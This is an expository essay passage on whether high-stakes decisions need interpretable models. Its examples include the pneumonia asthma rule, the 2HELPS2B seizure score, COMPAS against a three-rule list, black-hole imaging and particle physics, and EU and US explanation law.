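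Doctors can repair such a model one curve at a time. Suppose a patient's risk of death would be 10% without the asthma term, and the term is −0.3 on the model's logarithmic scale. The model then predicts a risk of 7.6%. Deleting the term returns the predicted risk to 10%, and changing the term to +0.3 raises the risk to 13%. Doctors must choose the new value using medical knowledge, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care, and withholding care to find out would be unethical.

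This complicates the idea that transparency lowers accuracy. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which only wants to predict what happens under the usual care. The asthma rule improves predictions on past records, so deleting it would probably lower the model's AUC while making the model safer.

The case is also relevant to whether people need to know what a model's parts stand for. The doctors could object to the rule because they knew what asthma was. If the column had been called q7, they would have had no reason to doubt the rule.

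The asthma case is weaker evidence that people can find such faults only in transparent models. Anyone who suspected the neural network could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" for a few hundred patients and seen the predicted risk fall. Rudin mentions a later network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. The researchers noticed the problem even though the network was opaque. The advantage of a readable model is that people can find faults they weren't looking for.

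That advantage shrinks as the model grows. The model for hospital readmission used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that raised the predicted risk most for each of three patients. For one patient, most of these terms concerned frequent recent hospital stays. A doctor could use such a list to question one prediction, but a dangerous rule could easily go unnoticed among thousands of others.

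### A score that doctors can add up

Many seriously ill patients have seizures with no outward signs, which doctors can detect only by recording the brain's electrical activity (an EEG). Continuous recording is expensive, so hospitals need to know whom to monitor and for how long. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used 5,427 recordings from three American hospitals to create a score called 2HELPS2B:

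- brief bursts of rhythmic discharges: 2 points
- certain repeating patterns, on one side of the brain or independently on both: 1 point
- a known or suspected earlier seizure: 1 point
- isolated discharges of a kind linked to epilepsy: 1 point
- a repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second: 1 point
- extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern: 1 point

A total of 0 means a seizure risk of 5% or less. The risk is 12% for one point, 27% for two, 50% for three, 73% for four and 88% for five. A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated discharges has two points, and therefore a risk of 27%.

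RiskSLIM, a program that Rudin helped to develop, chose the items and the points by searching for the best model with a few whole-number weights. Struck and colleagues compared it with a standard method under the same limits. The two had almost the same AUC, 0.819 and 0.821, but RiskSLIM's predicted risks were much closer to the actual share of patients who had seizures, with a typical error of 2.7 percentage points instead of 8.9. When they let the standard method use any number of variables with any weights, it chose 21 and reached an AUC of 0.837, with a typical error of 2.0 percentage points. Making the score short enough to add up by hand therefore lowered its AUC by about 0.02. A neural network trained on the raw recordings might have done better than either, but they didn't test one.

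Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then checked the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium. Its AUC was 0.804 and its typical error was 4.0 points, neither of which differed significantly from the original results. An hour of recording was enough to calculate a useful score:

| Score after one hour | Patients who later had a seizure | Recommended monitoring | Chance of missing a seizure |
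|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 26.6% | at least 24 hours | 3.1% |

Testing a model on new patients in other hospitals gives much stronger evidence than testing it on held-out rows of the original data. But Struck and colleagues used only past medical records of patients whose doctors had already decided to monitor them. They didn't test whether patients do better in hospitals that use the score. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* has since applied the score to ordinary, shorter recordings, and *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether it is related to recovery and death, which it was not designed to predict.

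The arithmetic is simple, but a specialist first has to recognise each pattern in the recording, using definitions that neurologists had already standardised. The score is transparent to a doctor who knows those definitions, but most patients would find its items as obscure as a hidden unit in a neural network.

### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors often use treatments that nobody can fully explain. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) gives the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. London thinks people overestimate how much of medicine rests on well-understood causes. In his view, a hospital should mainly ask whether careful testing shows that a model is accurate and reliable for its intended use.

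Plausible explanations have misled doctors before. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because these heartbeats signaled a higher risk of sudden death. The reasoning seemed sound until a large trial found that patients taking either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo.

The pneumonia networks had not passed a test of this kind. They had done well on past records, which is the same kind of evidence as the finding that extra heartbeats predict death. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare deaths at hospitals that use a model with deaths at similar hospitals that don't. If a network sent people with asthma home, such a trial might reveal the harm, but only after some had died. It might also miss the harm if better decisions about other patients saved more lives than were lost among those with asthma,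 unless the researchers analysed patients with asthma separately.

A model also differs from a drug because it can depend on local practices, such as sending asthma patients to intensive care or using portable X-ray machines, whereas aspirin acts on the body in much the same way in any hospital. A trial in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will perform in another, and someone has to keep checking the model as practices change. Doctors who can read the model at least know which practices to monitor.

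Readable models need trials too, so none of this refutes London's argument. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### COMPAS and the three-rule list

US courts and parole boards use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. It uses more than 130 facts about each person, many of them from a questionnaire, and the company that owns it keeps the formula secret.

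In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodriguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that he had found a wrong answer on his questionnaire, but he couldn't show the board how much the error affected his score because he didn't know the formula. Nobody can tell whether the error caused the refusal. He was released in 2017 after a later hearing.

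Such mistakes are probably common. Rudin supposes that people entering the data get 1% of the answers wrong. About 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers would then contain at least one error, compared with 3% of those with three answers.

Three facts are enough for the rule list that Rudin's program CORELS found using records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these applies:

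- he is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, with similar rates of false positives and false negatives. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

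This is good evidence that the secret formula gives courts no extra accuracy, at least in that county, but it doesn't show that the three-rule list would be a good way to decide who goes free. The list is also wrong about a third of the time, and it counts being young and male against a person. Its advantage is that a defendant can see this and object, and a judge can see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin says COMPAS ignores that too, and suspects that many judges don't know it does.

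COMPAS is opaque mainly because its formula is a trade secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would help much less, because the network would still be too complex to understand easily. A law against secrecy could therefore do more than interpretability research to make COMPAS transparent, but it wouldn't solve the problem for large neural networks.

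Secrecy has also made it harder to settle whether COMPAS is racially biased. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a model to imitate COMPAS scores, and that model used race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other facts that are correlated with race. But ProPublica also found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica needed only the scores and later arrests to find this, so people can measure some kinds of unfairness without seeing inside a model, although they need to see inside to find the cause.

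Companies sometimes argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so gaming it would do good. The argument for secrecy is especially weak for scores based on age and past offences, which nobody can change. She thinks the real obstacle to transparency is commercial, because it is hard to make money from three rules that anyone can copy.

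### Paying with expert labour

Scientists also have to decide whether a readable model is worth the effort. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Because the telescopes are few and far apart, many different images fit the same data, and software has to fill the gaps. This process is slow. The first image, published in 2019, used observations from 2017, and one published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Neural networks could speed up the analysis.

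In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) ask whether astronomers should insist on transparent methods. Following Rudin, they hold that the main drawback is the expert time required, which the telescope's team is short of.

Particle physicists disagree about whether transparency only takes extra time or also reduces accuracy. In a 2018 review of neural networks at the Large Hadron Collider, Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson wrote that "we should anticipate a trade-off between performance and interpretability". A 2014 study supported this expectation. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson trained networks to recognise simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical type of Higgs boson. A deep network had an AUC of 0.88 when it used basic measurements of the particles, but only 0.80 when it used the quantities that physicists had designed to summarise them. The designed quantities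 were easier to understand, but they left out useful information.

Later work suggests that experts can sometimes recover what is missing. In 2020 Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson studied a network that classified sprays of particles slightly better than six standard formulas. They searched a large family of other formulas for ones that ordered the examples as the network did. The formulas they found closed the gap when added to the original six, and pointed to a physical property that others had overlooked. In astronomy, Doboszewski and Elder cite a 2022 study by Dold and Fahrion, whose interpretable models found star clusters about as well as existing methods.

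The initial loss of accuracy in particle physics was real, but some of it occurred because people did not fully know which quantities matter. Improving that knowledge took a good opaque model and several physicists, and the same approach may not work for every task.

The work of making a model interpretable can even improve its accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair notes and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains by reading its models, finding errors and false assumptions, and correcting the data. The most accurate models it ended up with were simple and used meaningful inputs.

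Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can rely on opaque methods if they check them well enough. Researchers should use training data that covers a wide range of possibilities, keep track of possible biases, and first test the method where they already know the answers. If they then use it on something new, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

One of their examples is a search for asteroids in old images from the Hubble Space Telescope. More than 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and a network trained on these found 2,487 more candidates. Astronomers checked the candidates and confirmed 1,701. Nearly a third failed this check, but that did little harm because experts could reject them.

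PRIMO, a method for making images, is another example of why transparency alone isn't enough. It produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO is less opaque than a deep network, but it fills gaps in the data using patterns from about 30,000 simulated images. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, no simulation matches all 11 facts that astronomers have tried to reproduce, and they can't tell which assumption is wrong. A method trained on such simulations could pass on their errors even if people clearly understood its steps.

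These conditions are much harder to meet in a court. Astronomers can inspect a suspected asteroid, but a parole board that keeps someone in prison never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released, so the decision changes the evidence, as with the asthma patients. Doboszewski and Elder also accept that the stakes differ, since misidentifying an asteroid harms nobody, while a prisoner may have a right to know the reasons for a decision.

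### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can generally refuse to be subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects, and can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to a clear explanation of how her data had been used. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be, and a company can do that even with an opaque model.

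The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals and some uses in courts and policing. Providers must document how a system works, allow for human oversight, and make it transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them. The Act doesn't require the model itself to be simple enough to read. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

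The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but it has older, more specific rules for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender may use any type of model as long as it can give the real reasons, which is difficult if it relies on a post hoc explanation that isn't faithful to the model. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that a judge could consider a COMPAS score in criminal sentencing even though the formula was secret, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits.

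These rules all require reasons, documentation or warnings, but none requires an intrinsically transparent model. Rudin has proposed a rule that would prohibit opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a transparent model performs equally well. Regulators would have to decide what counts as equal. The three-rule list would easily count as equal to COMPAS, but the seizure score has an AUC two points below that of a longer formula, and some hospitals might consider that difference important. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids this decision by requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are. Courts and hospitals could then see how much accuracy, if any, they would gain from the opaque model before choosing it.
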